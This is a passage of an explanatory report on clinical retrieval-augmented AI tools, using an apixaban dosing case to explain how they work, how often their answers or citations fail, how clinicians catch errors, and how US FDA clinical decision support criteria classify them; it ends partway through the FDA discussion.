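# Clinical retrieval-augmented AI: what medical device law, AI law and ethics codes require

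## What is a clinical retrieval-augmented tool, and which kinds of rules can reach it?

A clinical retrieval-augmented tool is software that answers medical questions by searching a collection of documents and having a language model write an answer from the passages it finds. Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and the collection the corpus. A corpus may hold journal articles, treatment guidelines and drug labels, or a single patient's notes and test results, or both. Clinicians use these tools to look up treatments and find information in long charts. Patients use them to understand their own results.

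In the United States, these tools became routine within about two years. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports on a study that JAMA published on October 15, 2026, about OpenEvidence, the most prominent product. OpenEvidence's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The study counted use but did not check whether the answers were right. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, as the French-language site iamedicale.org notes in *OpenEvidence* (2026).

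The rules that apply to a RAG tool depend on what the finished product is for, who makes it and who uses it. Neither US nor EU law has a separate regime for RAG.

### A dosing question

Suppose a 78-year-old man who weighs 70 kg has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke by letting clots form. His kidneys work poorly, with a serum creatinine (a blood marker that rises as kidney function falls) of 2.2 mg/dL. His doctor wants to start apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that hinders clotting), and asks a tool for the dose. Too little leaves him at risk of a stroke, and too much can make him bleed.

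The US label for apixaban sets the dose at 5 mg twice a day. It lowers this to 2.5 mg twice a day for patients with at least two of three characteristics: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This man has only one of them, so his labelled dose is 5 mg twice a day despite his poor kidney function.

The EU label has the same rule and adds that a creatinine clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min (an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter the blood) is enough by itself for the lower dose. The usual formula for a man gives (140 − 78) × 70 / (72 × 2.2), or about 27 mL/min, so his European dose is 2.5 mg. The correct dose therefore differs between Boston and Berlin, and the tool's answer depends on which label is in its corpus.

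### From question to cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into chunks, typically of a few hundred words, and stores them in an index. If a split separates "at least two of the following" from the three items that follow it, a later search may return only half of this dosing rule, which would give the wrong dose.

When a question arrives, the tool turns it into a search and ranks the chunks. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, compared the common ways of doing this on patient records at Stanford. BM25, a keyword method, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question, and rare words such as "apixaban" count for more than common ones such as "dose". Dense retrieval works on meaning. A separate model converts each chunk, and then the question, into a long list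 of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The tool ranks chunks by how close their embeddings lie to the question's, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question, c is the embedding of the chunk, and a value near 1 means a close match. A question about "poor kidney function" can therefore retrieve a note that mentions "renal insufficiency", even though the two phrases share no words. Dense retrieval consistently outperformed BM25 in the Stanford tests.

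Some tools search in several rounds, which developers call agentic retrieval. The language model issues a query, reads the results and issues another query until it has enough information or reaches a limit. For the dosing question, it might fetch the label first, then the latest creatinine, then the weight. Cahoon and colleagues found that agentic retrieval surfaced no more of the relevant facts than a single dense search.

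The tool then copies the best-ranked passages into the prompt, the text that the language model receives, along with the question and instructions such as "answer only from these passages". It rarely copies everything, because patient records often contain more text than any model can take in at once, and long prompts cost money. The 68 patients in the Stanford study had a median of 400 notes each, and one had 9,319. Keeping only the top 50 documents would have cut the cost of the whole test by 86% at one leading model's prices.

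The drawback is that the model cannot use what the search leaves out. Sometimes the search is limited for budget reasons. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Duke University's hospitals, the median cost was $1.51 for a task that searched a patient's whole history and $0.13 for one that searched the last 30 days. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the whole-history option and replaced it with a two-year window. A search limited to that window would miss a bleeding episode recorded only in a 2019 note.

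The model writes the answer from the prompt piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation. The retrieved passages make the correct figures likely but do not guarantee them. The tool also attaches citations, either because the model writes reference marks within the answer or because a later step matches each statement to a passage. A citation shows the reader where to check, but the cited passage may not support the statement. Researchers measure support as faithfulness, the share of statements in an answer that the retrieved passages support. An answer can be fully faithful and still omit something vital, which was the main failure in the Stanford tests.

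A language model with no search step writes from patterns learned in training. It has no retrieved document to cite, and its knowledge stops when training does. With RAG, a company can add a revised drug label to the corpus at any time without changing the model. A RAG tool also differs from a classical reference work, in which editors write and review each entry and every reader sees the same text. The tool composes a new answer to each question, and the clinician is usually the first person to read it.

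### The products of 2026

OpenEvidence is the main literature answer engine. A systematic review, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, describes it as RAG on curated sources with explicit citations. It is free for verified US health professionals. *OpenEvidence* (Paragi, 2026), an individual's assessment that draws largely on company statements, puts the corpus at 35 million publications, including the full text of the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA. The company also says the system rejects any answer it cannot link to a source. Paragi found no independent audit of the system and no public account of how it splits documents into chunks, so an outsider cannot tell whether the apixaban rule stays in one chunk.

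The rules depend heavily on a tool's purpose, so what clinicians ask it has legal weight. Of about 270 million queries in the JAMA study, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, so the dosing question is an ordinary one. According to iamedicale.org, treatment made up 33.1% of the total and diagnosis 13.9%, and between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's own field.

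Record assistants search one patient's chart. Duke built one called Scout, which runs inside its hospitals' electronic record system. A user types a task, such as summarising an admission, and Scout searches notes, laboratory results, medications and imaging reports in several rounds. Each claim in the response has a citation that links to the source note or data point. Yeh and colleagues report that 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks over the eleven months to August 2026. They also state that Scout "does not diagnose or recommend treatment", so it can find a patient's creatinine but leaves the dose to the doctor.

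The largest example for patients is Health in ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to US users on July 23, 2026. People connect their medical records and Apple Health data, and ChatGPT draws on whatever seems relevant to a question. OpenAI does not call this RAG, but fetching personal records to inform an answer is much the same thing. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, a figure that includes people who have not connected their records. The company also warns that a medication may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. Hospitals have begun to offer their own chat tools. *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* (Pennic, 2026) describes PatientGPT, which the health system Atlantic Health and the company K Health put inside the MyChart patient portal.

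These kinds of tool are already starting to merge. On December 3, 2026, OpenEvidence announced that any US hospital could connect it to the electronic health record for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The connected version combines published evidence with details from the patient's chart, such as several years of blood pressure readings. At the Los Angeles hospital system Cedars-Sinai, more than 60% of queries drew on the chart six months after launch, according to a company figure in Pennic (2026), *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*. In September, OpenAI had already given clinicians using ChatGPT for Healthcare a way to query patient charts and public clinical sources in one place, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through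 ChatGPT* (2026).

### Five versions of one tool

Suppose a single company sells the dosing tool in five versions.

- The literature version searches labels, guidelines and journals. The doctor looks up the rule and applies it to the patient herself.
- The record version searches the chart as well. It fetches the man's age, weight and creatinine and proposes 5 mg twice a day for him in particular. If the last recorded weight is two years old, it may use that.
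- The ECG version also reads the waveform of an electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity. It can report that the man has atrial fibrillation in the first place.
- The emergency version serves the team that receives him when he arrives bleeding and must decide within minutes whether to reverse the drug. Nobody has time to open the citations.
- The patient version answers the man himself, at home, when he wonders whether 5 mg is too much for his kidneys.

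Four of the five versions could use identical code for retrieval and writing, and only the ECG version needs a component that reads signals, but the law treats them very differently. In the United States, whether a tool counts as a device depends partly on whether a professional or a patient reads the answer, whether the input includes a medical signal, and whether the reader can check the reasoning in time. EU classification depends partly on what the software does for an individual patient.

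### The layers of rules

Device law comes first because it can apply before a product reaches anyone. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 governs most medical device software, and an independent body must check higher-risk products before sale.

AI law adds duties for the AI system itself. The main example is the EU AI Act of 2024, whose strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In the United States, several states have passed narrower laws.

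Liability law determines who pays after a patient is harmed. The claim may be against the doctor or hospital for careless treatment, or against the company for a defective product.

Hospitals and clinicians have their own duties to practise to a professional standard and protect patient data, whatever the product's status. For instance, US privacy law requires a hospital to sign a Business Associate Agreement with a company that handles patient information on its behalf.

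Ethics codes from medical associations and international bodies set expectations that statutes often leave out, such as candour with patients about the use of AI. A professional body may rely on its code when it disciplines a member, even though these codes are not legislation.

Among these texts, statutes and regulations are legally binding. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets them, and a proposal is not binding until lawmakers adopt it.

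The duties fall on different parties, whose names vary by statute. Under device law, the manufacturer is responsible for the product. Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. This can be confusing in American hospitals, where "provider" usually means a clinician. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) put OpenEvidence inside its record system in March 2026 (UTMB, 2026), so under the Act UTMB would be the deployer and OpenEvidence the provider. Duke, which built Scout and also uses it, would be both. Many of these tools run on a foundation model, a general-purpose language model supplied by another company.

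### Why purpose decides

Intended use, which EU law calls intended purpose, means what the maker says or shows the product is for. Under the EU regulation, the evidence is the label, the instructions, the promotional material and the maker's own clinical evaluation. The FDA's regulation allows slightly broader evidence, and the agency may infer intent from a company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. A company's knowledge that doctors use its device for something else is not enough on its own to establish intent.

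This is why the law focuses on the finished product. The FDA's discussion paper *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), which is expressly neither draft nor final guidance, observes that developers typically do not create foundation models for any one product or intend them as devices. Other companies usually adapt them, sometimes into products that do meet the definition of a device. The same foundation model could be used in a program that identifies tumour tissue on a biopsy image and in a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. The risk to the patient arises in the application, where the regulator can identify a responsible company and a purpose to test against. Similarly, under EU law, general-purpose software with no specific medical purpose typically is not a device (Blatti, 2025, *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical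 Devices*).

The FDA considers a device's technological characteristics as well as its intended use when it judges risk. A retrieval step that drops half a dosing rule would therefore matter in a review, though a tool's technique does not determine whether a review takes place.

Much can depend on a product's stated purpose, as OpenAI's range shows. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the consumer feature as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and says that OpenAI offers no Business Associate Agreement for it. The page directs hospitals and clinicians to separate products, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians.

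Such wording offers less protection than it appears to, at least where the tool's design or advertising contradicts it. A tool that reads a patient's chart and returns "5 mg twice a day" has recommended a treatment, even if a footer denies it. Open-ended tools are harder to classify because users can ask them for nearly anything. The FDA conceded in 2024 that uncertainty about the limits of a generative product's output can make the bounds of its intended use difficult to confirm. In the European debate, earlier scholars mostly placed summarising tools outside device law because they stop short of a diagnosis. Blatti argues that device law does cover software when doctors base their diagnoses on its summaries, which is close to how a record assistant is used.

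## How often are its answers wrong or unsupported, and do clinicians catch the errors?

Regulators tend to be more relaxed about a tool when a professional can check its answers, so it matters how often the answers are wrong and how often doctors notice. In one large safety test, clinical RAG products made fewer dangerous errors than general-purpose language models, and most of the dangerous errors were omissions. In a separate experiment, doctors rejected most wrong answers unless a citation seemed to back them up.

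Published error rates are hard to compare because researchers grade different things. A 20-sentence answer with one mistake fails if the grader marks whole answers, but scores 95% if the grader marks each sentence separately.

### The right document is not in the corpus

A search can return only what is in the collection it searches. Paragi's *OpenEvidence* cites an analysis of about 3,000 complex questions from physicians, in which a search of PubMed, the main index of medical literature, could answer only about 44%. The figure comes from Atropos Health, which has an interest in the result because its own database of studies, drawn from patient records, supplies OpenEvidence with answers to many of the remaining questions.

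The document may also come from the wrong country. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries ran standard searches on OpenEvidence for ten common conditions and told it where they worked. They rated about 88% of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate, but results for the US matched management guidelines better than results for the other countries. The evidence is weak because the raters were the paper's authors and made only 80 evaluations. Still, a mostly American corpus would produce this pattern, and a doctor in Berlin who asked about apixaban could get the dose recommended in the US.

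Tools that search the open web have the opposite problem, because their corpus includes blogs and news sites. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tested three Perplexity search assistants on 130 neurology questions in March 2025. Each assistant first searched the whole web, then only the sites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists graded the answers without knowing which version they were reading. The restriction raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% for the weakest assistant, and from 81% to 89% for the strongest. OpenEvidence scored 82.5% on the same questions.

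Those gains probably overstate the method's benefit, because the questions came from the academy's own guidelines and the restricted assistants were searching the sites that held the answers. The weakest assistant was also the most sensitive to bad sources. Its odds of a better grade halved when it cited a non-professional page, while the strongest assistant showed no significant effect.

A current corpus helps most with facts newer than the model's training data. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested five language models with and without CORA, a research assistant they built that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports in several rounds and cites what it uses. CORA raised GPT-5's score from 92.7% to 93.0% on existing exam questions, and from 77.1% to 80.5% on questions written from case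 reports that appeared after the models' training ended. Gemma 3, the weakest of the five, gained 8.6 percentage points on the exam questions and 22.7 on the new cases.

This comparison covers only the questions for which CORA rated its evidence as sufficient within three rounds of searching, which were 45.5% of the exam questions and 43.8% of the new cases.

### The search misses it, or the model uses the wrong passage

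*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of where RAG goes wrong, but the models it tested are now old. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B each answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half came from patients and half imitated the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the retrieved passages, the citations and the answers.

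For every question, the team had a list of statements that a correct answer must contain. The search returned 16 passages per question, and only 22% of them supported any statement on the list. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. Together, the passages covered a third of the required statements. The search did worse on the exam-style questions than on the patients' questions, apparently because details of history and symptoms made it less accurate. That is a concern for a tool that receives a whole case rather than a short question.

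The models then chose badly among the retrieved passages. On average, a GPT-4o answer cited 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones, and left out about half of the relevant passages retrieved. GPT-4o also produced 10% of its references from memory rather than from the search. Llama produced 38% of its references this way, and the experts could not trace 77% of those.

Retrieval made both models slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62%. When the search found support for statements that an answer was required to include, GPT-4o's coverage of those statements rose from 68.2% to 71.7% if it cited the support, but fell from 65.3% to 60.6% if it did not cite it.

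Kim and colleagues also tried two fixes. A filter discarded irrelevant passages before the model saw them, and a second search used the model's first draft as the query. Together, these raised Llama's accuracy by 12 points on one set of exam questions. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets but did not improve on three sets where it already scored well.

The newer results from CORA are better, as none of its five models lost accuracy overall when retrieval was on. Part of the reason may be that CORA checks whether it has enough evidence before it answers, which the basic pipeline in the older study did not do. Buyers will often have to ask whether a product does this.

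### The citation does not support the sentence

A model can also receive the right passage and misstate it. For example, the apixaban dosing rule based on age, weight and creatinine applies to atrial fibrillation. If a tool applied it to a patient with a clot in the leg, it would cite the label for a dose that the label does not recommend. In the experiment with GPT-4o, 97.1% of statements that cited a relevant passage were correct. The answers in that study averaged about 20 checkable statements, so a 3% error rate per statement would leave a mistake in many answers.

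Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, measured citation support on a larger scale. Their automated method, SourceCheckup, checks whether the cited source supports each statement in an answer. They ran it on seven models' answers to 800 common medical questions, which gave 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported, and some sources contradicted the statements they were cited for. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported.

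Automated graders can also make mistakes. In the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the automated grader SourceCheckup agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. That level of agreement is high enough to show a large problem, but not to distinguish between two products whose scores differ by a few percentage points.

Invented references have become much rarer in tools that search. The preprint's models without web access gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* reviewed eleven evaluations of OpenEvidence, up to January 2026, none of which found fabricated citations. Sources that only weakly support the answer are a more persistent problem. When physicians examined CORA's citations in 2026, they found at least one supportive source for 80.2% of questions, but judged only 60.6%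 of the individual sources supportive.

Answers backed by a source are still more likely to be right. Chanda and colleagues found that CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least one source backed its answer and 65.8% of the time when none did. About one in fourteen supported answers was wrong.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the decision at hand. The US apixaban label exists and supports the 5 mg dose, but it is the wrong source for a patient in Berlin. A link alone often shows only that the source exists. Some developers therefore check each claim after the model has written its answer. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* tests this approach.

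### Something important is left out

Suppose the tool answers the dosing question with "5 mg twice a day" and cites the US label. That label halves the dose for patients who also take ketoconazole, an antifungal drug. If the answer leaves this out, every sentence in it still matches the label, but a patient on ketoconazole gets twice the recommended dose.

Omissions of this kind were the main type of error in the most thorough safety test so far, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The test was based on 100 written consultations at Stanford in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Panels of physicians, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm. An error counted as severe only if all three raters of that action rated it severe.

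In results from mid-2026, the team compared 20 language models with four widely used clinical RAG tools. A doctor who followed the advice exactly would have risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The RAG tools had the lowest error rates, with no significant differences among the four. They also performed better when the researchers added case details that should not have changed the advice.

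The figures do not predict how many patients come to harm, because the cases were puzzling enough for a doctor to seek a specialist's opinion and the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, a higher share than with any system tested. A tool that omits some actions may still be an improvement for a doctor who cannot reach a specialist for weeks.

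### Product against product

In June 2026, two groups compared OpenEvidence with leading general models and reached opposite conclusions. Researchers at the New York hospital system NYU Langone reported in Nature Medicine that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a rival built on a long-established reference work. Spichak (2026) describes the dispute that followed in *Generalist Versus Specialist*.

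The study originally used 500 questions from public benchmarks, with a panel of AI models grading the answers. The answers to such questions may already have been in the general models' training data. One reviewer wrote in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that the design had "fundamental flaws". The researchers responded by adding 100 real questions from physicians, and three doctors graded each answer without knowing which tool had written it. The general models again scored higher. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had earlier asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stands by the study and its disclosures.

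In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of anonymous answers within their own specialty. OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on all five criteria. Its wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points on accuracy and by 38.8 on the quality of sources. However, OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the survey. Its lead was smaller among physicians who had no account with the company.

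The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU questions came from a hospital version of ChatGPT, so each type of tool did better on questions from its own users. The general models in the second comparison could also search the web, so it tested finished products rather than retrieval. That comparison also gives no error rate, because the better of two answers can still be wrong.

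Accuracy depends at least as much on the difficulty of the question as on the product. The systematic review found that OpenEvidence did best on structured questions covered by a guideline and that its accuracy varied in complex cases. Paragi cites a preprint in which OpenEvidence answered at most 34% of ten-option specialist board questions correctly and never replied that it did not know. That figure is second-hand and is reported without the number of questions, so it deserves caution. It is consistent with the practice of Adam Rodman, a Harvard physician, who told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups such as a drug dose and a general model for tricky cases.

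None of these comparisons followed patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies medical AI at MIT, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any such system improves patient outcomes.

### How often doctors accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Two recent experiments in pathology, where doctors examine tissue under a microscope, suggest it is fairly uncommon. They tested image-reading AI rather than RAG, but the doctor's position is similar. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue before and after seeing an AI's advice. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong judgement after correct advice in only 29. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice misled them, but it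 made the resulting errors larger.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much lower figure from a randomised trial. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and the pathologist clearly adopted the AI's mistake in only 12 of these. But the AI was wrong only 120 times in the trial, so the pathologists rarely had bad advice to accept.

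Both percentages are shares of all decisions, including the many in which the AI was right. To judge human review as a safeguard, it is more useful to know how often doctors who start with the right answer switch to the tool's wrong one. The CORA experiment provides this figure for a tool that retrieves and cites sources.

Chanda and colleagues recruited 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, who made 736 decisions. Each physician answered a question alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

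In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 17 of these 48 cases (35%), or 2.3% of all decisions. The overall rate of automation bias can therefore be low even when physicians are poor at catching the tool's errors, especially if the tool is usually right.

Doctors also fail to use good advice from AI. In a randomised part of the NOHARM study, 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans for the Stanford cases, some with help from GPT-5.4 and some without AI. Those with help scored higher, but still below leading models working alone. Wu and colleagues found in the chat transcripts that these physicians often left out good recommendations that the model had given them. They exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average. If physicians normally consult a chatbot this way, they are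 unlikely to notice much that its first reply omits.

### What showing the sources changes

The CORA results differed sharply depending on what the physicians thought of the sources. The table shows how often physicians changed their answer when they and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
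| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician gave up the correct answer | 2 of 25 (8%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

Apparent support thus made physicians more willing to follow CORA, whether it was right or wrong. Because it was usually right, they benefited overall. The 65% is a rough figure because it is based on 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive sources at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may have come from harder questions. Every physician saw the sources, so it is unclear how they would have done with the answers alone.

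Other kinds of explanation have not reliably protected clinicians from AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an earlier randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Physicians still want to see evidence. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) reports that their scepticism about language models often came from being unable to see how the evidence led to the conclusion. A tool that shows this removes a reason for doubt, which helps only if the evidence does support the conclusion.

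None of these experiments measured how often doctors open citations during ordinary work. The CORA physicians were told to rate every source, so they probably checked more carefully than a doctor would between appointments. The companies that run these tools could presumably count citation clicks in their logs, and those counts would be better evidence of how often doctors check sources in practice than any laboratory study.

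The OpenEvidence comparison offers some indirect evidence on whether clinicians catch errors. Feng and colleagues showed a third of their raters the citations and the rest only the text, and OpenEvidence led in both groups. The median rater took 127 seconds to compare two answers on five criteria, which leaves little time to read a paper. Raters also barely agreed on which answer was easier to verify. On a scale where 0% means no better than chance and 100% means perfect agreement, their agreement was 9% on that criterion and 23% to 38% on the other four.

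### Can a professional check the answer?

Much regulation assumes that clinicians will catch the errors. In the United States, for example, a decision-support tool can stay outside medical device law only if, among other conditions, a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The experiments suggest that this kind of review works well for some errors and poorly for others.

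Checking the cited source works best when the source plainly fails to back the answer. The CORA physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 such cases. Checking works much less well when the source looks right but the tool has misread it or applied it to the wrong kind of patient. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a missing warning about ketoconazole has no citation to open. The doctor has to already know that the warning should be there or read the whole label, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

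The experiment also made errors easier to catch, because dermatology physicians were answering dermatology questions with no patient waiting. In practice, many questions fall outside the doctor's own field. A cardiologist who asks about a skin condition is less likely to spot a plausible mistake, and a team treating a bleeding patient may have no time to look for one.

Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, argue for this reason that explainable and traceable output is not enough. They want studies of the hand-off from machine to doctor, including how much information to give, when and in what form. Doctors can miss a risk if the output leaves it out or surrounds it with too much other information.

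Relying on doctors to catch errors can be justified even if they miss some. Physicians using CORA corrected nearly five wrong answers for every right answer they changed to a wrong one, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that the tool helps on average. But that benefit depends heavily on how often the tool is right. When the tool is wrong and its source looks convincing, the doctor's review is a weak safeguard, so safety depends more on the tool's accuracy.

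## When is such a tool a medical device in the United States?

A RAG tool that advises clinicians can stay outside US device law if it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. Of the five versions of the apixaban tool, the literature version probably meets all four. The record version either meets them or fails one in a way the FDA has chosen to overlook. The ECG, emergency and patient versions are devices.

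### The four criteria

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease. Software can fit that definition. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some kinds of software out of it, such as programs for hospital administration and for keeping patient records, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Clinical decision support (CDS) has its own exclusion, in section 520(o)(1)(E). Software qualifies as non-device CDS only if it meets all four of these criteria:

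1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on blood or another sample), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system, such as ECG leads and their electronics.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
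3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The exclusion does not cover software that meets the Act's criteria for class III, the highest-risk class of device. After notice and comment, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can also issue a formal order bringing a software function back under device law if the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

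Those criteria are binding law. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets them, but it is guidance and binds neither the FDA nor companies. A company may take another approach if it satisfies the statute. The FDA first issued final guidance in September 2022, replaced it on January 6, 2026, and replaced that version on January 29. The last change was small. The January 6 version had moved the FDA's objection to time-critical software from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4 but still mentioned it in a sentence under Criterion 3. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review suspected an oversight, and the January 29 version deletes the reference.

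The FDA applies the criteria to each software function, so a single product can contain both device and non-device functions.

### What the tool may read

An ECG waveform is a pattern, so software that analyses one to detect atrial fibrillation is a device, even if an FDA-cleared machine produced the trace. But if a doctor has written on the ECG report that the patient shows signs of atrial fibrillation, that statement is medical information and a tool may use it. Similarly, the FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern.

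Most RAG tools read text, so they seem to meet Criterion 1 easily. Record assistants are less certain to meet it, because hospital charts contain many numbers and repeated measurements can count as a pattern. The FDA's examples of devices include software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly heart rate and blood oxygen readings from a patient's record, and software that estimates the size of a heart attack from 24 hours of results for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. But software that interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can qualify as non-device CDS. That panel includes creatinine, so the dosing tool could probably follow the man's creatinine from day to day.

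The FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements but does not specify how many readings per day count as continuous. A cautious developer could let a record assistant display frequent readings but not interpret them.

### Which sources count

Criterion 2 covers medical information. The FDA says the relevance of patient information to care should rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", a phrase that matters a good deal for RAG. In a footnote, it explains that these sources reflect widely recognised knowledge supported by scientific evidence. They include peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and consensus documents, and can also include textbooks and reference material from accredited institutions, government agencies and professional bodies. The FDA expects general medical information to be of similar quality, which includes not omitting anything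 material.

For a RAG tool, this depends mostly on the corpus. Drug labels, guidelines and journals fit the description well, but an open web search that returns blogs does not. The FDA also wants drug information to be current and its source to be prominent. For interaction alerts, it suggests linking directly to a trusted source such as DailyMed, the US government's library of drug labels.

A product's legal status can depend on whether its sources can be verified. In one FDA example, software uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary with a diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines. The FDA would not enforce device requirements against this software. If the same software uses information that can't be verified as coming from accepted sources, it becomes a device that the FDA intends to oversee. According to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq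 and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides for an FDA webinar, this is because the software fails Criterion 2.

The example suggests a problem for language models, which can generate sentences from their training data rather than from the retrieved passages. Nobody can trace such a sentence to an accepted source, even when it is true. A tool that answers only from the retrieved passages is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that fills gaps from its training data, although the FDA does not discuss this.

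It is also unclear how the FDA would treat tools that use newer kinds of evidence, such as the Atropos Health studies that OpenEvidence uses. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the FDA does not address tools that rely on novel data sources or emerging evidence.

### Recommendation or directive

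Under Criterion 3, the FDA lets software inform or influence a professional's decision but not replace or direct it. A list of treatment options for atrial fibrillation, even a ranked one, meets the criterion, but a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" does not.

In 2022, the FDA took the strict position that software was a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, report the objection that developers had to build artificial choices into their tools even where guidelines pointed to a single best treatment. For example, a dosing tool would have had to offer a second dose even when only one was appropriate.

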